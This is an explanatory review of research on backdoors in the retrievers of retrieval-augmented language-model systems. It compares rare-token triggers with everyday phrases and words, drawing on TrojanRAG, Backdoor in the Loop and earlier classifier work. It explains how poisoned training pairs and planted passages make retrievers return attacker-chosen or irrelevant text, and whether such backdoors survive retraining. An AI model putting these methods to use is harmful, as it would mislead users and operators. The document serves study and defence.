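# Natural and rare-token triggers in retrieval backdoors

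## Retrieval backdoors and the two kinds of trigger

A retrieval backdoor is hidden behaviour in the search component of an AI system. The component returns the passages it should for most queries, but when a query contains a particular feature, the trigger, it returns material that an attacker chose. Many language-model products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of texts, the corpus, for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model uses those passages to write its answer, so whoever controls the search results can considerably influence the answer without altering the language model.

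The trigger can be a string that nobody types by chance, such as "cf", or something people write every day, such as a name, a topic, a common word or a grammatical mistake. The choice affects how easily a defender finds the backdoor, how often ordinary users set it off, and what an attacker can do with it.

### How a dense retriever ranks passages

The retriever is the part of a RAG system that selects passages. Older retrievers match keywords; BM25 is the standard method of that kind. A dense retriever turns queries and passages into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, described an influential version. One neural network, E_q, encodes queries and another, E_p, encodes passages. Each produces a vector of 768 numbers, and the relevance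 score is the dot product of the two:

sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

The score is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. A passage's vector does not depend on the query, so the operator can compute all the passage vectors in advance (about 21 million in these experiments, which used Wikipedia) and encode only the query at search time. The retriever then returns the k passages with the highest scores.

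Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, when the passage with the answer uses the word "villain". A keyword search would probably miss that passage. Here is how a dense retriever might rank three passages for that question, using invented vectors of three numbers instead of 768. The query's vector is (0.9, 0.3, 0.0).

| Passage | Vector | Score |
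|---|---|---|
| An actor known for playing the villain Sauron | (0.8, 0.4, 0.0) | 0.84 |
| The trilogy's filming locations | (0.3, 0.8, 0.0) | 0.51 |
| An advertisement for a streaming site | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.12 |

The top score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.0 × 0.0 = 0.84.

The encoders learn from examples which texts belong close together. Each training example consists of a question, a passage that answers it and some passages that do not, and training raises the score of the right passage relative to the others. With only 1,000 question-passage pairs, Karpukhin and colleagues trained a retriever that beat BM25 on questions from real Google searches. A fairly small set of pairs can thus determine what the retriever treats as relevant, which helps both honest developers and attackers who can tamper with the pairs.

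### Altering the retriever or planting passages

Suppose adding a trigger word to the question moves its vector to (0.5, 0.2, 0.8). The villain passage now scores 0.48, the filming locations 0.31 and the advertisement 0.79, so the advertisement comes first. An attacker can cause this by changing the encoder or the corpus.

An attacker who changes the encoder trains it to associate the trigger with the attacker's material. This requires either access to the data on which the victim trains the retriever or a victim who downloads a retriever the attacker has already trained. The second route is plausible because, as Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) pointed out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, an attacker could pretend to host a copy of a standard model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) or offer a model supposedly specialised for one field. Usually the attacker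 must also get a passage into the corpus, because even a compromised retriever can return only what is there.

Planting passages does not change the retriever. Changing a word in a query changes the vector that any encoder produces for it, so an attacker can write a passage that scores highly for queries with the trigger and poorly for the rest. The attacker needs a way to add text to the corpus, for example through a public wiki or a website that the operator's software collects. The attack often requires read access to the retriever's weights, but not write access. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, note that two well-known attacks of this type, Phantom and AgentPoison, assume full knowledge of both the retriever and the language model. Another, AIP, works without full knowledge. Full knowledge of a retriever is not hard to get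 when its weights are public.

Tran and colleagues call the altered retrievers "training-time" backdoors and the planted passages "test-time" ones. Most research seems to focus on the corpus. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 attack studies by where each attack first acts. They found that 42 begin with the stored knowledge and only five with the query, the ranking or the retriever. These counts cover RAG attacks in general, including many without a trigger. The boundary between categories is also somewhat arbitrary, as the survey lists *Backdoored Retrievers* among the corpus attacks even though it implants its trigger during retriever training.

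### Rare-token and natural triggers

With either kind of trigger, somebody has to put it in the query. A rare-token trigger is a string that almost never occurs in ordinary queries. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, either a word or a piece of one. Users do not type such a string on their own, so the attacker has to get it into the query by typing it, by controlling software that rewrites queries, or by persuading users to paste in text that contains it.

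A natural trigger is one that ordinary users enter without knowing it is a trigger. If the trigger is a politician's name, everyone who asks about that politician by name activates the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to enter the trigger.

The definition depends on what people type, which can differ from what looks normal. A fluent, polite phrase may appear in hardly any real queries, while a misspelling may be common. Tran and colleagues describe AIP's trigger as rare but natural, and several other attacks use triggers of this kind. The label "natural" is not very informative for these triggers until someone counts how often they occur.

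### Where "cf" and "mn" came from

Researchers began using nonsense strings as triggers before retrieval backdoors existed, in work from around 2020 on text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate email. Backdoor research had begun with images, where the trigger was a small pattern in the corner of a picture, and a meaningless token was the obvious counterpart in text.

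Kurita and colleagues used the rare tokens "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers. They poisoned a pre-trained language model so that the backdoor would survive when a victim trained the model further on clean data. In one example, adding "cf" to a negative film review raised the estimated probability that it was positive from 0.10% to 100%. When the attacker knew the victim's dataset, the trigger flipped 100% of the predictions on negative reviews in their sentiment test, against 4.2% for a clean model. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed between 91.5% and 93.1%, depending on the method, compared with 92.9% for the clean model.

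They gave two practical reasons for choosing rare strings. A common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated text, and someone would notice. The victim's further training would also tend to overwrite what the model had learned about a common word, but a word that rarely appears in the new data keeps its poisoned meaning.

*BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) tested triggers at several levels, from invisible characters to verb tenses, and found that frequent words made worse triggers because clean examples containing the word interfere with learning the backdoor. Tenses showed the same pattern. An unusual tense, the future perfect continuous ("will have been watching"), worked almost perfectly. Switching to the present perfect lowered attack success and ordinary accuracy by about 10% on a set of film reviews in which 44% of the texts already used that tense. On another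 set, where only 5.3% did, attack success fell by 0.5%. A trigger is easiest to learn when it never appears with a label other than the attacker's target, which is almost guaranteed for a nonsense string.

Rare strings also suited this research because someone attacking a spam filter writes the spam and can easily add "cf" to it. This reason does not carry over to search, where the intended victim usually types the query.

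### From tokens to syntax, style and meaning

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) argued that inserted tokens break a sentence's grammar and fluency, so simple filters can remove them. They proposed using sentence structure as the trigger instead. Their software rewrote sentences to begin with a subordinate clause. For example, a remark that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." On film reviews, this trigger achieved 98% success, close to the 100% of rare words, with almost identical accuracy on clean text. However, it needed a lot of poisoned training data, 20% of the examples in that test.

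Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), another group with the same lead author, used writing style as the trigger in *Mind the Style of Text!*. They rewrote text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, tweets, poetry or song lyrics, and the attack success rate exceeded 90% in almost all cases. They reasoned that style suits a backdoor because it has little to do with the task. A review can be favourable in any style, so a model can learn a false rule about style without becoming worse at judging reviews.

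These triggers are less ordinary than they may seem, because they still rely largely on rarity, in grammar or tone instead of vocabulary. *Hidden Killer* used whichever of twenty candidate sentence patterns was least frequent in the training data. The style attack used whichever style the victim model could most easily distinguish from normal text. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that a distinctive style such as the Bible's may work better as a trigger but is also easier to spot as an outlier.

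The success rates also need to be discounted somewhat. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the backdoor was not the main cause of the high success rates for style and syntax triggers. They propose subtracting the rate at which the same inputs fool a clean model. In their style experiments, Qi and colleagues rewrote film reviews in various styles until one version fooled an untampered classifier, and they succeeded for 91% of the reviews. Allowing repeated attempts overstates the effect of a single rewriting, but the result shows that changes in style can fool a model with no backdoor.

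More recent attacks use the meaning of words, or combinations of words, as triggers. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor that activates only when two ordinary words, such as "instantly" and "frankly", appear in different parts of a prompt. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports success rates above 94% for meaning-based triggers in language-model agents, and uses combinations of two or three words to limit false alarms.

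All of this is background to retrieval backdoors rather than evidence about them, because a classifier chooses among a few labels while a retriever ranks millions of passages. The old triggers are still used as test cases. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026), a study of a defence, uses rare tokens, a fixed phrase and the *Hidden Killer* sentence structure as its three attacks.

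### What the studies measure

The attack success rate is the fraction of tested triggered queries on which the attack achieves its aim, but that aim varies between studies. In some retrieval studies, the attack succeeds when an attacker passage appears among the top five results. In others, the language model must also give the wrong answer the attacker wanted or refuse to answer.

These are different events. A planted passage can reach the top five and have no effect because the model relies on the other four. A 90% success rate for retrieval may therefore describe a weaker attack than a 70% success rate for wrong answers, so figures from different studies cannot be ranked together. The definition can also vary within a single study. Huang and colleagues define success as a particular label in classification tasks and as a particular sentence in the model's response in others. The classifier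 research also suggests checking, for any retrieval figure, how often the attacker's passage would have come up without the backdoor.

Accuracy on clean queries measures how well the system still works when the trigger is absent. For retrievers, a common measure is top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the k returned passages contains the answer. People are likely to notice an altered retriever if it loses much accuracy. If the attacker only plants passages, the retriever is unchanged, so counting how often those passages are returned for clean queries is more informative.

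Natural frequency is the share of ordinary users' queries that contain the trigger. If a service handles a million queries a day, a trigger found in 1% of them, with a success rate of 60%, affects 6,000 queries a day. A nonsense string with a success rate of 100% affects none until somebody inserts it. Ranking the two attacks by success rate alone would put the nonsense string first, which is wrong for most purposes.

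### Two senses of stealth

Researchers often call a backdoor "stealthy" without specifying whom it is hidden from. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between hiding a backdoor from the people who deploy a system and hiding it from the people who use it. Deployers can inspect the system's inputs, so the trigger must look normal to escape their notice, while users see only the system's behaviour, so ordinary use must not activate the backdoor.

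Avoiding accidental activation and evading detection are conflicting goals for a trigger. The rare token "cf" almost never activates a backdoor by accident, but it is easy to catch with a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A whole sentence about going to the cinema with friends passes that filter, but Yang and colleagues found that fragments of it, like those in real reviews, also activated the backdoor. Their solution was to make the backdoor depend on several words occurring together, an idea that Huang and colleagues later applied to prompts.

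Retrieval complicates both senses because an inspector can examine the queries, the corpus or the retriever's weights, and a trigger that is invisible in one may leave traces in another. For example, a person's name looks ordinary in a query, but the passage planted to match it may read very strangely.

In a spam filter, accidental activation hurts the attacker because it exposes the backdoor and gains nothing. In a search system with a natural trigger, it can help the attacker, because the user who unknowingly sets off the backdoor is often the person the attacker wants to reach. But every such activation also gives someone a chance to notice that the results are wrong.

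## Nonsense tokens and a polite phrase in one system: TrojanRAG

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tests both kinds of trigger in one attack on RAG systems. The attacker uses the rare tokens "cf", "mn" and "tq", while unsuspecting users trigger the backdoor with stock phrases such as "Can you tell me". The rest of the attack is nearly the same for both, so the results come close to a direct comparison.

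### How the attack works

The attacker trains a retriever, adds false passages to a corpus and publishes the two together as a tool for giving language models up-to-date knowledge. Anyone who installs the package gets both parts of the backdoor, but the attack would fail if they used only the retriever, with their own documents. The attacker does not modify the language model or need to know anything about it. Cheng and colleagues saw this as a major advantage because many commercial models are available only through an online interface, and a backdoor inside a model may disappear when the developer updates it.

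In the question-answering tests, the false answer depends on the question word: "Jordan" for "who", "China" for "where" and "2024" for "when". A user who writes "Can you tell me" and then asks who sings a song in *The Lion King 2* is meant to get the answer "Jordan". For each target question, GPT-4 wrote five passages that made the false answer look right. For Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, this came to 6,000 false passages for 1,200 questions, in a corpus of about 5.2 million.

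The training method is the usual one for dense retrievers. For a query q and a passage t that it should find, training reduces this quantity (in simplified form):

−log [ exp(s(q, t)/α) / Σ exp(s(q, k)/α) ]

Here s is the similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over t and the passages k that compete with it, and α is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity count. The quantity is small only when t scores well above its competitors. The passage t is correct for clean queries and false for triggered ones. Only 2% of the Natural Questions training queries had a trigger, so the retriever learned mostly from clean examples.

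If one retriever has several backdoors, the trigger "cf" might fetch a passage meant for "tq". Cheng and colleagues try to prevent this with "orthogonal optimization", in which training for one trigger should not disturb the others. In their examples, each trigger has its own type of question and its own false answer. To support their claim, they plot the query vectors in two dimensions, and the queries with each trigger form a separate cluster away from the clean ones. Some of that separation may come from the question words, since "who" and "where" questions differ even without triggers. They also give a proof, but it assumes that the training problem is convex (shaped like a single bowl, with one lowest point), which is not true of training neural networks.

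### Rare tokens against the phrase

Cheng and colleagues tested four language models with about 7 billion parameters each, all from 2024 or earlier and far weaker than current ones. They also report that the attack worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows the exact-match rate, the percentage of triggered queries for which the model's reply contained the attacker's chosen answer. The first four datasets consist of questions. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive, and in AG News, it identifies the topic of a news item.

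| Dataset | Vicuna, rare tokens | Vicuna, phrase | Llama 2, rare tokens | Llama 2, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 90.0 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| WebQuestions | 74.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 | 90.0 |
| HotpotQA | 75.0 | 60.9 | 78.1 | 64.8 |
| MS MARCO | 80.3 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| AG News | 86.3 | 70.7 | 87.6 | 80.2 |

Rare tokens work better in eight of the twelve comparisons and the phrase in four, so neither kind of trigger is consistently more effective. On Natural Questions the difference is one point for both models, and a third model, ChatGLM, scored 83.5% with either trigger.

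The phrase's large lead on WebQuestions is weak evidence, because that dataset had only 180 poisoned queries in total. The phrase scores there are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which would fit a test of 30 questions. In that case, a score of 90% means 27 out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 97%.

The gaps on HotpotQA and AG News come from larger sets, so they are harder to attribute to chance. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, rare tokens led by 8 to 14 points with all four language models. These four results are weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be, because the models were probably reading the output of the same two retrievers.

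These gaps may be due to repetition rather than rarity, because Cheng and colleagues inserted the rare token three times in each query ("cf cf cf") and the phrase only once. Repetition matters more in longer texts, and HotpotQA questions and news items are longer than most search queries. Kurita and colleagues adjusted for length in their classifier experiments, using one trigger word for short film reviews and 30 for long email chains. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that a single trigger was less effective in long reviews, and that inserting one every ten words restored the effect. A fairer comparison would insert both triggers the same number of times.

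Prompting also affects the comparison. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, without giving examples, rare tokens clearly outperformed the phrase on Natural Questions, where the two had nearly tied. Vicuna gave the attacker's answer for 96.5% of queries with rare tokens and 88.0% with the phrase, and Llama 2 did so for 93.5% and 83.0%. In a separate test of whether retrieved text could get models to answer harmful requests, the exact-match rates overlapped almost completely, ranging across five models from 15% to 61% with the attacker's triggers and from 9% to 69% with the users'.

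With a clean retriever and a clean corpus, Vicuna gave the attacker's answers in at most 7% of its replies, so chance explains little of its results under attack. For ChatGLM on Natural Questions, however, this baseline was 57%, and the attack added only about 27 points. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the high baseline.

### Accuracy on clean queries

Without a trigger, the backdoored systems performed about as well as the clean one. Vicuna's exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions was 42.0% with the clean retriever, 39.3% with the rare-token version and 43.8% with the phrase version. On HotpotQA the figures were 20.5%, 19.8% and 21.5%, and on SST-2 they were 92.1%, 92.2% and 91.7%. Llama 2 lost up to 4 points, with the largest drops for rare tokens on Natural Questions and for the phrase on WebQuestions. Cheng and colleagues seem to have trained one retriever for each set of triggers,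 since they report separate scores, so the figures don't show how well a single retriever would handle both sets.

### Whether rare tokens survive later training

Cheng and colleagues chose rare tokens partly to stop later training on clean data from removing the backdoor. This would be an advantage for an attacker, because operators may train a downloaded retriever further on their own questions. But TrojanRAG does not include a test of this, which would require training both versions of the retriever on clean question-passage pairs and measuring the attack success rate again.

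Kurita and colleagues made the same argument for classifiers, but their results show that a rare trigger does not guarantee that a backdoor survives further training. When the victim trained with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the success rate of their strongest method on film reviews fell from 100% to 63%, although the triggers were just as rare. They also used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers, and these still flipped 100% of the negative reviews after further training. Such names are familiar to many people but presumably almost absent from film reviews. The argument depends on how rare a trigger is in the victim's training data, and an everyday phrase can be rare there too.

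*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes a more direct test, again on a classifier. The triggers were nine ordinary words that appeared between 128 and 40,124 times in the victim's 8,000 product reviews. After the clean training, the researchers counted how many copies of each trigger were needed on average to change the classifier's prediction. The most common word, "the", took 1.7 copies, the rarest, "useful", took 3.5, and "that" took 4.3. Frequency made no clear difference. Relevance to the task seemed to matter more, as "great" took 8.4 copies and "bad" took 14.8. In another experiment, training on 512,000 clean reviews completely neutralised the attack, even though its triggers included the nonsense string "uw".

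This undermines the assumption that common words are always the first triggers to be lost. It does not contradict the finding by Chen and colleagues that frequent words make worse triggers, because that finding concerned how well a model initially learns a backdoor. "Can you tell me" carries almost no information about what the user wants to find, so it might last well as a trigger in a retriever. But if the operator's training data contained many real questions that begin this way, the retriever would learn to match them with correct passages, and the backdoor could disappear. We cannot tell from the TrojanRAG experiments which of these would happen.

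### Whether users would set off the phrase

Cheng and colleagues added the phrase to benchmark questions and did not count how often it occurs in real queries. They counted question words such as "who" and "where", but only to choose the false answers. The success rate for the phrase therefore applies only to people who happen to use it.

The phrase is unnatural in the classification tests, where Cheng and colleagues put "Can you tell me:" in front of film reviews and news items, including one about a Wi-Fi card for a handheld computer. A user would be very unlikely to do this by accident. The scores of 97% and 100% on SST-2 show that a retriever can learn a phrase as a trigger, but they are not evidence that ordinary users would activate it.

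The tests also omit close variants such as "Could you tell me". The attack reaches fewer people than the politeness of the phrase suggests if only the exact wording triggers it. If variants also trigger it, the attack reaches more people, but the attacker has less control over who they are.

Cheng and colleagues found that triggers not used in training could also activate the backdoor. They present this as an advantage, because the attacker could look for less conspicuous triggers later. But the retriever may have learned to react to many kinds of extra words at the start of a question. If so, a harmless opening such as "Quick question" might also produce "Jordan". The accuracy tests on clean queries could easily miss this, since benchmark questions usually lack such openings.

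### Later tests of TrojanRAG

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DisarmRAG*, reran TrojanRAG on Natural Questions as a baseline for their own attack. They told the language model to check whether the retrieved text seemed trustworthy and to add its own knowledge where necessary. With these instructions, the attack succeeded for 41% of queries with rare tokens and 42% with "Can you tell me?". The two triggers remained nearly tied, at less than half of the original success rate. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, likewise found little difference between two common words and the symbol "##" as triggers in a system that searches repeatedly.

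The retriever found the false passages perfectly with both triggers, but the language model often rejected them, which lowered the success rate. The cautious instructions probably explain much of the drop, since instructions of this kind cut the average success of five other attacks from 82% to 22%. They may not explain all of it, because Dai and colleagues also used different models and a different retriever from the original study. When the planted passage instead contained an instruction to rely only on the retrieved text, TrojanRAG's success rose to 62% with rare tokens and 65% with the phrase.

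The same study raises a doubt about how much the trigger contributes. TrojanRAG's false passages are about the user's question, so a retriever might return them without any backdoor. In another test by Dai and colleagues, an unaltered retriever found 80% of the fabricated passages planted for the target questions, with no trigger in the query. Cheng and colleagues compared TrojanRAG with a clean system that had neither a backdoor nor false passages, so the comparison cannot separate the trigger's effect from that of the planted text. A better control would keep the false passages in the corpus and ask the same questions without the trigger.

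Dai and colleagues trained TrojanRAG on Natural Questions and also tested ordinary retrieval on datasets not used in the attacker's training. Recall, the share of relevant passages that appear among the first 100 results, rose from 77.3% to 79.6% on Natural Questions but fell from 70.6% to 63.2% on HotpotQA and from 67.1% to 60.1% on MS MARCO. A buyer who tested the retriever only on Natural Questions would see an improvement. Comparing it with the original on other datasets would reveal the loss, although honest training on a single dataset can cause a similar drop.

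## The words "author" and "how" against the symbol "##" in agentic search

TrojanRAG's false passages might have misled the language model even without a trigger. *Backdoor in the Loop*, by Xu and colleagues, avoids this problem because the attacker cannot change the corpus. Instead, the victim downloads a compromised retriever, which then searches the victim's own documents. Xu and colleagues trained a separate retriever for each of three triggers (the common words "author" and "how", and the symbol "##"), using the same amount of data and training time for each. They then tested the retrievers in a system where a language model searches several times before it answers.

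### How a search agent uses a retriever

An ordinary RAG system searches once, using the user's question. In agentic search, a language model, called the agent, writes its own queries, reads the results, and either searches again or answers.

*Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks who founded the honky tonk (a country-music bar) at the centre of John Travolta's third major acting role. The agent first searched for "John Travolta third major acting role". One retriever returned a passage about the film *Urban Cowboy* that mentions a bar, Gilley's Club. The agent then searched for "Gilley's Club founder" and correctly answered Mickey Gilley. For the same first query, another retriever returned a general biography of Travolta. The agent guessed that the film was *Get Shorty*, looked for a honky tonk in it, and eventually gave the wrong name.

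A poor result in the first search can therefore spoil the later ones, which helps an attacker who controls the retriever. But the agent writes the queries, so a trigger in the user's question could easily disappear. The query "Gilley's Club founder", for example, keeps almost none of the question's wording.

It does not disappear in these experiments, because Xu and colleagues followed the *Agentic-R* design, which attaches the original question to every retrieval call. In round t, the retriever receives the pair

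x_t = (Q, q_t)

where Q is the user's question and q_t is the agent's query for that round. Liu and colleagues did this to help the retriever find passages that are useful for the whole question. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average when they left the question out. The side effect is that a trigger in Q reaches the retriever every time the agent searches.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose software sends only the agent's own query to the search engine. A trigger in the user's question would work only if the agent repeated it in its query. An agent has little reason to repeat "##" and would often drop "how", but it might well write "author" even when the user had asked who wrote a book. The three triggers could therefore perform quite differently in such a system, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

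Repeated searching can also protect a system. According to *KidnapRAG* (2026), agentic systems resist planted passages better than ordinary RAG because the agent can ignore weakly relevant text and continue its own reasoning. This helps less when the retriever is compromised, since every new search goes through the same retriever.

### Three retrievers with matched training

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and the corpus was Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues tested two widely used dense retrievers, E5 and Contriever, each on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA.

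Each backdoored retriever's training set had 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones, about 9% of the total. In each poisoned example, the query contained the trigger and the passage marked as correct was one that the original retriever had ranked very low. This trained the retriever to return irrelevant text whenever the query contained the trigger. The attacker here only wants the agent to fail, not to give a particular false answer, so the measure of success is the drop in answer quality.

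Xu and colleagues measured quality mainly with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Pedro Rodríguez" and the agent answers "Rodríguez", every word in the agent's answer is correct (precision 1), but it includes only half of the correct words (recall 0.5). The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The table shows average F1 scores as percentages.

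| Dataset and retriever | Original retriever | "author", clean | "author", triggered | "how", clean | "how", triggered | "##", clean | "##", triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 | 55.9 | 25.0 | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 | 52.9 | 24.7 | 52.9 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 | 72.0 | 50.5 | 71.2 | 52.4 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 71.1 | 52.2 |

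On clean questions, every backdoored retriever scored within two points of the original. With a trigger, F1 fell by 19 to 31 points. On HotpotQA with E5, scores for the three triggers were within 1.2 points of each other, a difference that chance could easily produce with 1,000 questions. Rarity gave the attacker almost no advantage. The rare symbol, "##", left the highest F1 score in all four rows, though sometimes by a tiny margin. On TriviaQA, "author" left scores more than five points lower than "##" with both retrievers, which is harder to explain by the choice of questions. But Xu and colleagues seem to have trained only one retriever per trigger in each setting, so some of the difference may reflect chance variation in training.

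The three triggers may also have nearly tied on HotpotQA because they all pushed the agent's score as low as it could go, in which case the test could not show which was strongest. Even with useless search results, the agent can answer some questions from memory or by guessing, so the score can't fall to zero. Xu and colleagues do not report the agent's score without search, which would show this minimum. They could also have weakened the attack by poisoning fewer examples, to bring out differences between the triggers. Their 9% poisoning rate is more than four times the rate Cheng and colleagues used for TrojanRAG on Natural Questions.

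The floor might also help explain why TriviaQA scores fell less. A language model is more likely to remember the answer to a single trivia question than to a question that combines several facts. Xu and colleagues similarly attribute the larger losses on HotpotQA to its need for evidence from several documents.

The result for "how" is surprising because Chen and colleagues found that frequent words made worse triggers for classifiers. "How" is one of the most common words in questions, yet it worked at least as well as "##" in every row. Xu and colleagues do not say what they did with clean training questions that already contained "how". If they removed those questions, as an attacker also could, the retriever never saw the clean examples that Chen and colleagues blamed for the weakness of common triggers.

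The symbol "##" is slightly more common than "cf". Hardly anyone types it into a search box, but it marks a heading in Markdown, a formatting language popular with programmers. Someone who pastes a Markdown document into a chatbot could include it by accident.

### Questions that already contained "author"

For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues inserted the triggers into existing questions. Users wouldn't naturally write a question with a stray "author" in it, and the extra word might make the retriever or the agent perform worse even without a backdoor. The comparison doesn't control for this, because the original retriever received only unmodified questions. One extra word probably doesn't cause a 25-point drop, but it may cause a drop of a few points.

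A separate test solves both problems. Xu and colleagues collected questions that already contained "author", such as ones beginning "Who is the author of", and gave them unchanged to the original and backdoored retrievers. They describe 90 such questions, but apparently used 90 from each dataset, since the exact-match scores are all multiples of one-ninetieth. Exact match counts only answers identical to the correct one. The agent could search at most three times.

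| Dataset and retriever | F1, original retriever | F1, backdoored retriever | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 56.4 | 21.7 | 34.7 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 55.8 | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 82.5 | 66.7 | 15.8 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 81.1 | 67.2 | 13.9 |

Ordinary questions therefore activate the backdoor. On HotpotQA with E5, the agent answered 39 of the 90 questions exactly right with the original retriever and 11 with the backdoored one. The TrojanRAG experiments include no such test.

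The effect on TriviaQA was smaller than the drop of about 23 to 26 points when Xu and colleagues inserted the word themselves. The difference may be partly noise, because with so few questions the TriviaQA figures could be off by ten points or so in either direction. The agent may also already know who wrote famous books. With the original retriever, it scored about ten points higher on these questions than on TriviaQA in general.

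Xu and colleagues did not repeat this test for "how". In real questions, "how" usually belongs to a phrase such as "how many" or "how long" and indicates what kind of answer the user wants. The retriever might respond less strongly to "how" in these phrases than to a "how" inserted into an unrelated question. The result for "author" makes accidental activation by "how" likely, but we don't know how large the effect would be.

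### Returning one document for every question

In a targeted version of the attack, the word "author" makes the retriever return one particular document, whatever the question. Xu and colleagues chose a passage about Pavia Cathedral in Italy that was already in the corpus. A real attacker might prefer an existing article that criticises a competitor.

The passage appeared among the top three results for 99.9% to 100% of triggered questions. It stayed there as the agent changed its queries, and ranked first in more than 99.7% of all searches. F1 fell by 22 to 30 points compared with clean questions. In examples from a later version of this retriever, the agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci" to both a question about the helicopter that carries the US president and one about a Mexican racing driver. The cathedral passage mentions Leonardo, but this does not prove that the agent took the answer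 from it.

The backdoor controlled the search results more fully than the answers. With E5 on TriviaQA, the cathedral passage came first in nearly every search, but the agent still answered 43% of the triggered questions exactly right, compared with 64% of the clean ones. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent can reject an irrelevant passage, find better evidence later or rely on what it already knows.

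The passage appeared for 1.8% to 2.7% of clean questions, whereas the original retriever never returned it. Xu and colleagues do not explain these cases. Words similar in meaning to "author", such as "writer", may have partly activated the backdoor, or the agent may have written "author" in its own queries. The agent's queries are probably not the main cause, because in most of these cases the passage appeared in every round, which suggests that something in the original question was responsible. An operator who logged the results could notice the same cathedral passage appearing for one unrelated question in every 40 or 50.

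The agent also searched more when the trigger was present, about three times per question on HotpotQA instead of 2.2, and 2.5 times on TriviaQA instead of 1.6. The extra searches did not correct the answers. In another version, Xu and colleagues trained the retriever specifically to prolong the search. At the strongest setting, the average number of searches on triggered questions rose from 2.2 to 4.0 on HotpotQA and from 1.5 to 2.9 on TriviaQA. Answers took 80% to 126% longer, and F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. An attacker could use this to run up a company's computing bill, and with a common trigger would not need to send any queries.

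### Whether "author" survives further training

The TrojanRAG experiments left open whether a retrieval backdoor with an everyday trigger would survive if the operator trained the retriever further on clean data. Xu and colleagues tested this for the trigger "author" with the retriever E5. They trained the compromised retriever on 27,500 clean question-passage pairs for 5 to 30 passes. The best triggered F1 after this training was 25.5 on HotpotQA, compared with 25.6 before, and 47.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 46.7 before. Setting the smallest 30% of the weights in most of the network to zero before the clean training made almost no difference.

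Xu and colleagues did not run the same test on "##", but the "author" backdoor lost almost none of its effect, so a rare trigger could hardly have done better. This weakens the argument that an attacker needs a rare token to make a backdoor last. "How" would have been a harder test because many more clean questions contain it.

The clean pairs also came from the same public training data the attacker used, and may have been the same pairs. The retriever already handled those well, so training on them again would change it little. An operator with different questions might have more success. Detectors varied in how well they separated triggered questions from clean ones, and Xu and colleagues weakened the signals the detectors used.

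### What the clean score leaves out

The backdoored retrievers look harmless on clean questions, which in this study are questions without the trigger. The clean score therefore doesn't measure the harm to ordinary users who happen to type the trigger. This omission matters a great deal for "how", but hardly at all for a nonsense string that ordinary users are unlikely to type.

Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *MS MARCO*, collected about a million questions that people had typed into Microsoft's Bing search engine, and 16.8% of them contained "how". Suppose a service receives questions with the same share of "how", and that those questions suffer as much as the HotpotQA questions into which Xu and colleagues inserted the word. With E5, the average F1 over all questions would be

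0.832 × 55.9 + 0.168 × 25.0 = 50.7

The original retriever scored 55.5. Users would lose nearly 5 points on average, and one in six would lose about 30. But the "how" retriever's clean score is 55.9, which looks like a slight improvement. This calculation is only a rough illustration, because it combines two different sets of questions and nobody has measured the effect of "how" where it occurs naturally.

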